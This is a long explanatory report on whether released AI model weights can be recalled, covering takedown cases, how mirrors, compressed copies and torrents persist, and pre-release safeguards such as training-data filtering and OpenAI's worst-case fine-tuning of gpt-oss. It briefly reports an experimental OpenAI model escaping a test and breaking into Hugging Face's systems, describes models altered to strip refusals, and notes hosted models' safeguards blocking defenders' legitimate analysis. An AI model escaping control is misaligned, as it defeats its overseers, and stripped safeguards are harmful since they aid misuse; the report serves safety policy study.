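Anthropic has promised to release changes that might affect quality gradually and to watch each one for longer. How well this works will depend on what Anthropic measures. If an update reduced the share of programming tasks a model completes correctly from 70% to 67%, the provider would need to compare results from about 3,750 tasks on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. A large provider handles that many tasks very quickly, but it is hard to know which ones the model got right, because user satisfaction does not prove that an answer is good, as OpenAI discovered with GPT-4o.

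## Traces of released weights after attempts to remove them

A provider can withdraw a hosted model within hours. Companies and websites have also tried to withdraw weights that people had already downloaded, and the copies that remained are the best evidence on whether this can work. These cases were not designed as experiments, so there is no identical model that stayed available for comparison.

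### Four removals, 2023 to 2025

On 24 February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 billion to 65 billion weights, to researchers who applied for access and agreed not to use it commercially. A week later someone posted a link to the whole package on the message board 4chan, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, and users soon put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face. Meta sent takedown requests. On 20 March it sent GitHub a copyright notice asking it to cut off access to a project that helped people download the weights (Meta, 2023). GitHub applied the notice to that project and 402 copies of it. But the 4chan link used BitTorrent, which passes files directly between users' computers. CyberScoop reported that month that LLaMA was easily available through various such links, which a notice to GitHub could not affect. Meta later published newer Llama models for anyone to download,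 so it had less and less reason to pursue the old ones.

Microsoft withdrew its language model WizardLM-2 within hours of publishing it on 15 April 2024. Its researchers had released the model without a required test for toxic language, and apologised the next day in a post quoted by Android Authority. Several people had already downloaded the model and uploaded it again, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. The largest version, with 141 billion weights, was back on Hugging Face by 16 April under another user's name. It was still there in 2026, when Hugging Face's *WizardLM-2-8x22B* page showed 9,808 downloads in the past month. OpenRouter also still sold access by the word, under Microsoft's name, on its *WizardLM-2 8x22B* page, so people could use the model without downloading it.

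The cloud company OctoAI had just begun hosting WizardLM-2 when Microsoft withdrew it. OctoAI kept the model available and had a testing firm, Vijil, test it for toxicity. WizardLM-2 scored 98.3 out of 100, compared with 89.5 for the model Microsoft had built it from. Both firms were advertising their services, and Microsoft's own test might have found something else. But if the only known defect was a missing test, anyone hosting the model or holding a copy had little reason to delete it.

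Runway published the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 2022. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) reports that the model's training data included hundreds of images of child sexual abuse and that offenders were using it to make more. Hugging Face was asked for the article why it hosted the model, and in late August 2024 the page disappeared. Hugging Face said it had not removed the page, and Runway did not comment. The model had been downloaded more than six million times in the previous month. The model-sharing site Civitai continued to offer it, along with hundreds of derivatives.

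Within about two weeks, users had uploaded a replacement copy to Hugging Face itself. In late 2025 the site showed 2.36 million downloads for this copy, a figure that normally covers the past month. Downloads of the main copy had therefore fallen by about 60%, but the removal may explain little of this, because newer image generators had appeared and other copies had taken some of the traffic. The cloud service DeepInfra was still offering the model under Runway's name in 2025.

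In May 2025 Civitai banned models that imitate real people, under pressure from payment companies. Most of these models depicted women, and users were making sexual images with them without the women's consent. Civitai deleted at least 50,000, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. But it had announced the ban in advance, and users organised to save the models before they were deleted. Users uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face under names such as "Test model", so that a search for the person's name would not find them. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports that some stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them, and that others were still online after the removals that followed.

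Civitai is the only one of these cases with a known total. About a tenth of the deleted models had reappeared on Hugging Face when 404 Media looked, though the archivists probably saved the most popular ones first. Some of the trade may also have moved to 4chan, where *It Takes a Forum* (2026) found a brief rise in the sharing of such tools in July and August 2025 and suggests the ban as a possible cause.

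In a later study, *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected posts from one 4chan board between January and March 2026 and found working links to 1,451 models made for sexual images. Nearly all the links led to a single archive. Of the models there, 63% had disappeared from Hugging Face or Civitai at least once but could still be downloaded. This figure does not show what share of deleted models survived, because a model that had vanished completely would have had no working link and could not have entered the sample.

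### Removals in 2026

Some users specialise in altering released models so that they no longer refuse dangerous requests, and others in repackaging the altered models. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 such models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026, and 8,164 compressed copies of them, an average of about 2.4 each. One producer's 192 models accounted for about 1,800 of the copies, and without that producer the average would be 1.9. The counts are approximate because an AI model sorted the entries and no person checked its work.

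One account had published 936 of the compressed copies, more than a tenth of the total. After 10a Labs finished collecting its data, the account and all its models disappeared from Hugging Face. 10a Labs writes that the models persist as copies elsewhere, but does not say how many of the 936 it found again. Other accounts had probably repackaged many of the same models, since anyone can compress a model from its public original. Still, a count of the surviving copies would have made this the best-documented removal so far.

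In November 2026 Hugging Face removed a model marketed for cyberattacks. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that many similar models remained. In July the site had hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having no safeguards. The removal left other copies and variants on Hugging Face's own servers, although no technical obstacle prevented the company from deleting them.

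### How copies persist

The simplest way for weights to remain available after removal is through a *mirror*, a copy that someone uploads to another page or site. Mirrors of weights are exact. According to its Hugging Face page, one archived copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 has the same *hash* as Runway's original file. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and it changes if even one weight changes. A site could use hashes to block exact copies of a file it has removed. Researchers had a list of hashes for the models Civitai deleted, so Hugging Face could in principle have found the re-uploads despite their misleading names.

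Compression stores each weight less precisely, which gives the file a new hash and so defeats this check. At two bytes per weight, the largest WizardLM-2 takes up 282 gigabytes. Hugging Face's *WizardLM-2-8x22B-GGUF* page offers a compressed version of roughly 85 gigabytes, split into 21 files. Compression also lets people run the model on cheaper machines, so the copies that are hardest to recognise may be the ones most people can use. Other versions are made for particular hardware. A year after Runway's page disappeared, Hugging Face still hosted a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that Apple had converted for its own devices.

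Peer-to-peer sharing needs no host. BitTorrent divides a file into pieces, and everyone who downloads the file can pass pieces on to others. A short link identifies the file by its hash, and the download works as long as the people online have all the pieces between them. The French company Mistral first published its model Mixtral 8x7B this way in December 2023. NTIA describes BitTorrent as designed to prevent control by any one party. The website Pirate Face (*Turn AI into torrents that live forever*) offers torrents of other people's models and claims that nobody can take them down. Torrents don't necessarily last forever, because they stop working when the last people sharing them lose interest, which is most likely to happen with unpopular models.

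Only the owner of a private disk can delete the weights saved on it. After Runway's page disappeared, the programmer Nair explained that software would still work if it had already saved the model on the user's machine. Software that had to download the model from the deleted page would fail until the user entered the address of another copy.

Derivative models can outlive the original, since a fully fine-tuned model contains a complete, slightly changed set of the original's weights. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) reports that hundreds of versions without safeguards appeared after OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Some derivatives still need the original to work. Most of the real-person models from Civitai were *adapters*, small files that work only with a larger image generator. An adapter would be useless if every copy of that generator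 disappeared, but the generators are among the most widely copied models.

### Why downloads do not count copies

Download counts don't show how many people still use a withdrawn model. A company whose test system downloads the model 50 times a day adds 1,500 downloads a month as a single user, while a university that downloads it once and copies it to 200 computers adds one. A monthly count also leaves out anyone who saved the model in 2024 and has used it daily since, and includes people who download it but never run it.

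The counters also leave out torrents, other websites and the customers of cloud services. Hugging Face does not track every copy even on its own site, and it lists one converted version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 as having no download count. Each derivative has its own counter, so a model's figure can fall while its derivatives become more popular. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) makes this criticism of measures that count only direct downloads. The figures for WizardLM-2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5 therefore show continuing interest in both models, but they cannot be converted into a number of copies or users.

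### How makers patch released weights

A maker corrects released weights by publishing a new version and hoping that people switch. DeepSeek published a major update to its R1 model in 2025, though Özcan and colleagues describe it as a performance improvement rather than the repair of a defect. Makers of open-source software have worked this way for decades. *Responsibility follows control*, an essay on dri.es by the founder of the website software Drupal, describes how Drupal's security team keeps a reported flaw secret while it prepares a fix, then publishes a warning and tells site owners to upgrade.

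If the maker replaces the weights file on the same page, a program that checks that page each time it starts can pick up the new weights almost automatically, but one that runs offline or requests a specific version will not. People who hold copies of the weights also have a better reason to delay updating than most website owners do. A security patch usually leaves a website looking and working as before, while new weights can change any of the model's answers, so a careful business has to test everything again.

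Derivatives add further delay because the maker's new version does not change them. Whoever fine-tuned the old weights has to repeat the work on the new ones and publish the result. According to the 2025 *Atlas*, more than 5% of the language models examined were at least five successive modifications away from the original. If each of five developers in a chain independently had a 50% chance of adopting a fix, the fix would reach the last model about 3% of the time. Most image models are only one step from the original, so a fix depends on fewer developers.

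Many users had not voluntarily replaced Stable Diffusion 1.5 by August 2024, when it was the most popular image generator on Hugging Face. By then Stability AI, which had funded the model, said that its later image generators used filtered training data and had strong safeguards. Hugging Face was also encouraging people to use a safer version that suppresses inappropriate images. Many users probably kept version 1.5 for ordinary reasons, such as having adapters that worked only with it, but some will have preferred it because it lacked the newer safeguards.

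Researchers measured how quickly servers were patched against Heartbleed, but no study appears to have measured how quickly holders of old weights replace them. The available evidence suggests that old versions stay in use for years. People were still downloading WizardLM-2 two years after its withdrawal. Cui and colleagues attributed about 42% of the fully synthetic images in their 2026 sample to the Stable Diffusion family, whose early versions date from 2022. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which tracks downloads and derivatives on Hugging Face, also finds that American models remain relatively popular long after release.

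Makers may lose interest in repairing older models. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites earlier research on Hugging Face which found that, as a model ages, changes to its weights become rarer compared with changes to its documentation and settings. That would leave a growing share of users with a version nobody is working on. The finding doesn't show that those versions are defective, since makers also have no reason to change weights that work well.

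### Can released weights be recalled?

The claim that released weights cannot be recalled is well supported if taken literally. After each company withdrawal described here, people could still get the model, and no maker is known to have recovered every copy of a popular model.

The evidence comes almost entirely from models that many people wanted. NTIA quotes GitHub's view that obscurity is the normal state of anything posted online, and this may apply to models too. The *Atlas* identified 33,870 source models, of which 1,612, or about 5%, had been deleted from Hugging Face. The researchers knew of these only because other models still named them as their source. Nobody has checked how many of them survive elsewhere. If a student deletes an experimental model that ten people had downloaded, it may well be gone for good. But the student has no way to find out, so a maker deciding whether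 to release a dangerous model should not count on deletion to remove every copy.

These cases are weak evidence about whether removal reduces use, because most of the removals were not thorough. WizardLM-2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5 remained available on Hugging Face, the site they had been removed from. In 2025 a Hugging Face user called aki0327 found the Stable Diffusion page missing and posted on the forum to ask for access to be restored. Another user soon replied with the address of an identical copy.

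A removal that also covered the mirrors, the compressed versions and the cloud services would make the model much harder to use. Users would have to know that a torrent existed, trust that the file was genuine and have a machine able to run it. For a model as large as WizardLM-2, that would exclude most people. 10a Labs found indirect evidence that such obstacles matter. Of the 1,643 applications it identified on GitHub that use models without safeguards, 43% mentioned Ollama, a tool that installs a model with one short command, and only 14% mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face. New applications increased from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The rise began as Ollama matured, several months before the number of altered models surged. Better models or other causes may also explain the rise, but the timing suggests that convenience influenced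 developers more than the number of models available.

Convenient access also depends on a few companies and people. Three accounts produced 52% of the compressed copies in the 10a Labs count. If Hugging Face, Ollama and the main cloud services all acted against a model, they could probably end most casual use of it within days. But new accounts could replace the old ones, so the sites would have to keep searching for new copies. They would also have to agree that the model was defective. Civitai, for example, declined to remove Stable Diffusion 1.5 without evidence of misuse.

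How much it would help to remove a model from the main sites depends on who causes the harm. Removal would do little against a small, well-funded group that wants the model for one serious attack, since the group needs only a single copy. It could do more against harm by large numbers of people acting on impulse, but even casual users can get help. On the board that Cui and colleagues studied, most people who asked for sexual images of someone they knew could not make them, and a small core of skilled users made the images for them. The most prolific had produced 780 items. A missing download page would not deter someone like that, and a single saved copy would be enough to serve everyone who sends that person requests.

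Researchers could run a better test the next time several sites agree to remove a model. They could choose a similar model that stays available and compare how often each appears in new applications, forum requests and cloud traffic in the months before and after the removal. They still couldn't see private copies, but the comparison would show how much public use the removal had prevented.

### The case for permanence

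Many people see the inability to recall weights as an advantage. They have seen hosted models disappear through no fault of their own, as Claude Fable 5 did in June 2026. Hugging Face (2026) argues that governments can adapt open models to local data under their own laws and run them on domestic hardware, without depending on foreign cloud companies. Hugging Face benefits from the popularity of such models, but the argument does not depend on its motives. A country that has the weights and suitable chips can keep using a model even if its maker, or its maker's government, objects.

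Hugging Face benefited from that independence in July 2026, after an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into its systems. Its security team tried to analyse the attack records with leading hosted models, but the records contained malicious commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The team instead used GLM-5.2, a model with released weights from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs*. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) also reported that the requests were blocked.

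This is a strong example of why defenders want a model whose rules they set themselves, but it is weaker evidence for permanence, because a hosted provider could have checked who was asking and made an exception. OpenMined, which develops technology for this kind of controlled access, proposes roughly that. But arranging an exception takes time, which a team responding to a break-in may not have.

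Scientists want models to last for a different reason. To repeat an experiment that used a model, they need the same version, including its faults. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) examined 8,931 mentions of AI models in biomedical papers. In 41.6% of them, the model had a confirmed retirement date within two years of publication. A third of the 172 papers citing Claude Sonnet 3.5 came out after Anthropic retired it in October 2025.

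The study measured a risk and did not count failed attempts to repeat experiments, and some results may be easy to reproduce with a newer model. Released weights don't guarantee that a result can be reproduced, because a researcher also needs the original instructions, settings and software, and must have kept the file or know where to find it. A paper that relied on Runway's page for Stable Diffusion 1.5 now has a dead link, but readers can find another copy and use its hash to confirm that it is the same model, which they can't do with a retired hosted model.

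Holders of released weights can also repair a model themselves. A hospital that finds its model giving bad advice about a drug can fine-tune it or add a filter that day, without persuading the maker that the problem matters. It can do this even if the maker has closed or moved on to newer models, whereas the owner of an old printer vulnerable to Heartbleed had to wait for an update that might never come. But the hospital's repair protects only its own patients unless it publishes the new version and other hospitals install it.

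## Experiments on safeguards built into weights before release

Once a model's weights are released, a user such as a hospital can repair its own copy, but the maker cannot repair all the others. A safeguard meant for every copy therefore has to be built into the weights before release. The maker can control what the model learns, train it to refuse dangerous requests, and test it before deciding whether to release it. Özcan and colleagues report that the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI encourages makers to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to users, because they can hardly monitor a model after release.

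According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, refusal training gives little lasting protection in released weights because people can undo it within minutes, even in versions designed to resist tampering. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model.

### Filtering the training data

A model that refuses to explain a subject still has the knowledge in its weights. If the developer removes all text on that subject before training, the model should never learn it, and anyone who wants the model to know it must teach it from the beginning. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea by training several language models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion weights and learned from about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

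The researchers removed biology that might help someone make a biological weapon. To avoid handling truly dangerous material, they used facts about virology, genetics and the history of bioweapons as a stand-in. These facts are related to dangerous knowledge but fairly harmless themselves. An AI model first listed technical terms from 24,453 documents on these topics. The filter then flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms.

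The strictest version discarded everything it flagged, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. In a milder version, a second AI model reread the documents flagged for the final stage and put the harmless ones back, so the filter removed only about 5%. This second check used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

The standard test of what the models knew offers four answers to each question. Guessing should score 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so the researchers dropped every question that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also prepared a version with 1,076 questions in which the model had to judge each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. On the 868 multiple-choice questions, they did worse than the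 unfiltered model, as intended, but not as badly as models protected by *circuit breaking*, a defence added after training that scrambles a model's processing of a chosen subject.

The filtered models showed no noticeable loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension. The researchers also tested the models on school and college biology, but left out virology and medical genomics because those subjects overlap with the material they had removed. The results therefore don't show how much less useful a filtered model would be to vaccine developers, who are probably among the people with the most to lose from filtering.

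The most important result for released weights is that the filtered models resisted further training on the missing subject more than ten times as long as models with defences added after training. The researchers continued this training for up to 10,000 steps (small adjustments of the weights) and about 300 million tokens. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia text did not weaken the effect of filtering, whereas circuit breaking soon stopped working. This matters because many businesses adapt released models to their own documents and could accidentally remove a weaker safeguard.

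O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much training. The 300 million tokens are about 0.06% of the text the models originally learned from, and someone who can run a hundred steps can probably run many thousands. They think finding suitable text may be the greater obstacle. Creating the stand-in documents and the test cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. If they are right, filtering could stop an amateur but not a well-funded laboratory. Casper and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the experiment, think it is unclear how much of an obstacle the lack of text would be.

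### What filtering leaves behind

A model can use information it has never learned if someone supplies it. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant summary. Many AI models can now search the web, so they may find such text on their own. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the same search engine without the model, which limits how much the model adds. But a model that has learned biology might be better at choosing what to search for, as human experts are. According to Casper and colleagues, nobody had tested this in large models.

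Circuit breaking made the models worse at using dangerous text that someone supplied, so it complements filtering. However, no combination of defences withstood every attack the researchers tried. They also tried to teach the models false information about the removed subject by training them on rewritten scientific documents. This added little protection and often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because the documents still made them familiar with the vocabulary of biology.

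Filtering also appears to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data and found that the models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs particular facts to explain a laboratory method, and that those facts come from a small share of documents, whereas it can be rude or agree to a harmful request without them. Removing a few subjects from the training data would be unlikely to prevent a fault like that of the GPT-4o update, which flattered ChatGPT's users.

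The main result calls for caution for two further reasons. The filter's list of terms came from the same project as the test questions, so the filter may have suited this test unusually well. The team also attacked its own defence. Casper and colleagues write that developers of defences added after training often report resistance to thousands of examples or more, while outside testers find that the best last only several hundred steps. Data filtering may hold up better, but it needs the same outside testing.

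The small size of the models is another limitation. Kimi K3, a model with released weights from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, about 400 times as many as the models in the experiment. Larger models tend to learn more from each document, so a filter that misses a few documents may be good enough for a small model but not for a large one.

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss suggests that partial filtering may achieve very little. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company roughly halved the text from several biology datasets used in training. gpt-oss still performed about as well in biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. This was not a controlled experiment, since the models may have differed in other ways, but the result is not surprising.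 If several documents contain the same fact, removing half of them will often leave at least one.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the problem of general abilities

In October 2026, Moonshot AI tried filtering on a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as a further-trained version of K3. During development, the model became steadily better at breaking into software. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot traced this to security material in its general training data and to security exercises in its *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practises tasks and the training system rewards success. The company removed both from the training of the version it planned to release but kept the ordinary programming tasks.

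Moonshot then measured the effect on an in-house test using recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the core of the Linux operating system. For each task, the model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to write an attack that would let it run any command. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version 81% and K3 33.3%. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another model with released weights, scored 85.7%.

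Without the cuts, the new model would have gained 57.2 percentage points over K3. The cuts removed 9.5 of those points, about a sixth, and doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. The test may understate the effect on harder attacks, because the unfiltered version could already do nearly everything in it. Even so, anyone can now download a model that solves four fifths of these tasks.

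The likely explanation is that hacking depends mostly on abilities that Moonshot wanted to keep. Someone who can read a large program, work out why it fails and keep trying different approaches has many of the skills needed to attack it. Tests of gpt-oss by Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI support this explanation. They found that most of the model's failures at hacking came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up on promising approaches too soon. A developer who corrects those weaknesses to improve the model as a programming assistant will probably also make it better at hacking. In biology, by contrast, a developer can remove specialised facts with less effect on the model's other uses.

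Moonshot's result leaves open whether filtering could work for hacking. The company filtered in the later stages of training and built on K3, which had already learned from a vast amount of text, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the start. Doing the same for hacking would mean training a model of K3's size from scratch, which would be very expensive. It might still fail if models learn most of the skill from ordinary programming. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question because attackers and defenders need very similar abilities.

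The 81% figure also applies to the model as released, before anyone has trained it further. Refusals are unlikely to make up the difference. NIST reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop attacks in tests by British and American government evaluators.

Moonshot's stated principle is that released weights should not extend what AI can do in cyberattacks; it did not aim to make the model harmless. It judged that K3.1 Pro was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that defenders need capable models to check old software that rarely gets a security review. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that the company published the weights on Hugging Face in early November.

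The argument about defenders has some force, as Hugging Face's use of a downloaded model after the July break-in showed. The comparison with closed models is weaker, because a closed model comes with its provider's controls, and releasing the weights of an equally capable model gives attackers that capability without those controls.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

A maker can also test how dangerous its model could become if other people modified it. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI created harmful versions of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, and did not publish them. It wanted to know whether an attacker could raise the model's capabilities to the level OpenAI calls "High", which in biology means that the model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. It also wanted to know whether the release would significantly advance what models with released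 weights could do in biology.

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but who could not build such a model from scratch. They first made a version that almost never refused. They then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to the web, and another to be as capable as possible in cybersecurity. They left out AI self-improvement, a third danger that OpenAI tracks, because they judged the model far from High in that area.

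The main comparison was with o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had rated below High. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four internal biology tests and did worse on the other three. On a set of outside tests, it did about as well as o3 and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web access.

Further training made much less difference in cybersecurity. The researchers trained gpt-oss on 264 practice challenges, but its score on professional-level challenges rose only slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. They estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each challenge to solve 75% of them. Someone searching for flaws on a private computer might be able to make that many attempts, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention. In simulated networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed an attack without hints.

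OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the altered model did not reach the High level in either area. Wallace and colleagues wrote that the release might add slightly to the biological capabilities available in released weights but would not significantly advance them. The findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

Testing the modified model gives stronger evidence than testing the unmodified one, which would mostly have measured how often the model refused. The released version scored zero on one biology test because it would not answer. OpenAI had an interest in a favourable result, but it described its method and its weak points. Its training data were limited, its software for guiding the model was fairly simple, and an attacker might gain more by restoring the biology text that OpenAI had filtered out. OpenAI did not give rival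 models the same extra training, so their worst-case abilities were probably higher than its comparison suggested. That would make the added risk from gpt-oss smaller.

Judging a model only by what it adds to existing ones can let small increases in dangerous ability add up to a large one, as Wallace and colleagues also recognise. If each new release scores three points higher than the last on a test of dangerous ability, no single release looks like a major advance, but after ten releases the score has risen by 30 points. A maker therefore also needs a fixed limit, as OpenAI had with its High level.

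The reassuring result for gpt-oss is weak evidence about newer models. In the government tests reported by NIST, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5. OpenAI used a different network, so the results are not directly comparable, but each new model needs its own test. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no leading model with released weights, apart from gpt-oss, whose maker had reported testing harmful versions before release.

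### Which methods look most promising

The UK AI Security Institute compared the available methods and identified two as among the most important: data filtering for reducing the risk, and audits with full access to the weights for measuring it.

| Method | The Institute's assessment |
|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Among the most important methods, but difficult to do accurately on text from the whole web |
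| Audits with full access to the weights | Among the most important methods, because outsiders can test modified versions |
| Training designed to resist tampering | Easy to undo at present |
| Filters supplied with the weights | Trivial to disable, but useful against accidents and unskilled misuse |
| Release in stages | Lets the maker watch how people use the model before full release |
| Stopping downloads and offering a safer replacement | Cannot reverse a release, but can slow the spread |
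| Keeping high-risk weights private | A strong defence against many of the risks |

These are the best guesses of the Institute's technical staff, who expect further research could change them. The Institute also helped carry out the *Deep Ignorance* experiment, so its favorable view of filtering is based partly on its own work.

Casper and colleagues name 16 open technical problems, several of which concern whether filtering training data would work outside an experiment. Developers need filters that cover many languages as well as images and video. They also need to know whether a model can work out dangerous methods from harmless documents that no filter would remove. A developer may not discover that a filter has failed until the end of a long training run, and may then have to start again.

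Researchers have no standard set of attacks for testing these safeguards, and a defence that withstands one attack may fail against another. Public sites host too many modified models for anyone to test each one thoroughly. Casper and colleagues leave open whether developers can ever make safeguards resistant enough to be a meaningful barrier to misuse.

Another proposal is to publish only part of the weights and keep the rest on the maker's servers for a trial period. Users could study most of the model, and the maker could still withdraw it. The split slows the model because the two parts have to exchange data for every piece of output, and researchers don't yet know how easily someone could reconstruct the missing part. Moonshot staged its release of K3.1 Pro more simply, offering the model on its own servers for nearly two weeks before publishing the weights.

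### Techniques invented after release

All these tests use the techniques that exist when the maker runs them, but the weights may stay in use for years. O'Brien and colleagues point out that attacks like theirs can establish only a lower bound on the worst a model could do. Even if the testers fail to get a dangerous answer, someone with a better method might still get one.

More testing with the same techniques doesn't solve this. If 300 independent attempts of one kind all fail, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such attempts would succeed. That bound doesn't apply to a method nobody has thought of. Similarly, CrowdStrike's faulty code passed every test for almost five months because no test had used the twenty-first field.

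A model can also become more dangerous without any change to its weights, for example if someone writes better software for guiding it through long tasks, connects it to a new search tool or combines it with another model. Casper and colleagues note that letting a model reason for longer, or training it on a few well-chosen examples, has sometimes raised its performance well above what its developer advertised. Unlike Anthropic with Fable 5, a developer that releases weights cannot add a filter to every copy later, so it has to decide before release how large a safety margin to leave.

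Researchers could estimate that margin by retesting old models. gpt-oss has not changed since August 2025, so they could apply the best techniques of late 2026 to it and measure how far its scores exceed OpenAI's original worst-case estimate. If the scores rose by ten points in a year, a maker would have reason to keep new releases well over ten points below its danger level, since people may use the weights for much longer than a year. Repeating the test on several models would show whether the increase is steady enough to plan for, though a sudden breakthrough could still raise scores by more than any margin based on past increases.

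## Calculations that weigh fast fixes, staged rollouts and irreversible release

Before sending out an update or publishing a model, a maker has to estimate how much harm a defect would do and how quickly people would correct it. Simple formulas can show which estimates matter most to the decision, but they cannot supply the estimates.

### Exposure over time

The patching curve for web servers also gives the number of defective units still in use t months after a fix becomes available:

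N(t) = N₀ × [(1 − c) + c × e^(−kt)]

N₀ is the number of defective units at the start, c is the ceiling (the share that will ever receive the fix) and k is the speed. The half-life is 0.693 ÷ k. Adding up N(t) over M months gives the exposure:

Exposure = N₀ × [(1 − c) × M + c × (1 − e^(−kM)) ÷ k]

The table applies this to one million units over two years. All the ceilings and half-lives are assumed values.

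| Setting | Ceiling (assumed) | Half-life (assumed) | Still defective after two years | Exposure (million unit-months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop recall | 70% | 5 months | 33% | 12.1 |
| Over-the-air recall | 99% | 1 month | 1% | 1.7 |
| Hosted model | 100% | 6 hours | 0% | 0.01 |
| Released weights | 50% | 6 months | 53% | 16.1 |

The workshop values reproduce the 61% completion rate that NHTSA found after five quarters, and the over-the-air values roughly match Tesla's Autopilot recall. The half-life for the hosted model fits a rollback that takes about a day, as GPT-4o's did. Each "unit" in that row is a user. The values for released weights are guesses, because nobody has measured how quickly people replace old copies.

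For released weights, the ceiling on the share of copies that ever change affects total exposure more than the speed at which they change. The 500,000 copies that never change contribute 12 million of the 16.1 million unit-months of exposure. Halving the half-life would cut the total by 12%, while raising the ceiling from 50% to 75% would cut it by 25%. Over ten years, the copies that never change would account for 93% of the exposure.

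The formula probably understates exposure for released weights, because it assumes a fixed number of copies, while people may keep downloading the old version. It also assumes that patching proceeds at a constant speed, although the Heartbleed scans showed that it slows down.

The result also depends on when counting starts. *Aftershock* (2026), a study of flaws in Android phones, counts from either the day the developers of the underlying Linux code fix a flaw or the day the flaw becomes public. Both leave out the time before anyone wrote a fix. For a hosted model, that earlier period can be most of the total. OpenAI began rolling back the flattering GPT-4o update three days after its full release. With a million users, those three days would add about 99,000 user-months, compared with 12,000 during the rollback.

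### When a staged rollout pays

A supplier that stages an update accepts a delay in order to catch faults early. Five quantities determine whether this is worthwhile:

- p is the chance that the update is faulty.
- d is the chance that the canary group reveals the fault in time.
- L is the loss for each machine that breaks.
- h is the hourly harm for each machine that lacks the update.
- T is the delay in hours.

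Suppose the supplier has N machines to update. If it sends the update to all of them at once, the expected loss is p × N × L. If it starts with a canary group containing a share f of the machines, a faulty update breaks only f × N machines when the group reveals the fault, and all N when it does not. The other (1 − f) × N machines also spend T hours without the update. The expected costs are:

Instant push: pNL

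Staged rollout: pNL × (1 − d + df) + (1 − f) × NhT

Subtracting the breakage under staging from the breakage under an instant push leaves a saving of pNL × d × (1 − f). Staging is better when this exceeds the cost of delay, (1 − f) × NhT. Dividing both sides by (1 − f) × N gives:

p × d × L > h × T

The size of the canary group cancels out, so it affects the decision only by changing d. A larger or more varied group is more likely to reveal a fault.

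Suppose one in 4,000 ordinary updates is disastrous, which is roughly one a year at CrowdStrike's pace. If the canary group catches 90% of such faults and each broken machine costs $600, staging saves an expected 13.5 cents per machine. If an unpatched machine has a one-in-a-million chance each hour of a break-in costing $10,000, each hour of delay has an expected cost of one cent. A three-hour delay therefore costs three cents per machine, so staging is clearly better.

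Now suppose attackers are already using the flaw and the hourly chance of a break-in is ten times higher. A three-hour delay would cost 30 cents, so an instant push is better than a three-hour rollout. But the break-even delay is 81 minutes, so a rollout shorter than that might still be better than an instant push.

A shorter wait also catches fewer faults. If the canary group can reveal at most 90% of faults, and those faults take an average of half an hour to appear, the best delay is about 100 minutes for the ordinary update and 30 minutes for the one under attack. On these assumptions, the supplier should skip the canary stage only if waiting costs more than 27 cents per machine per hour.

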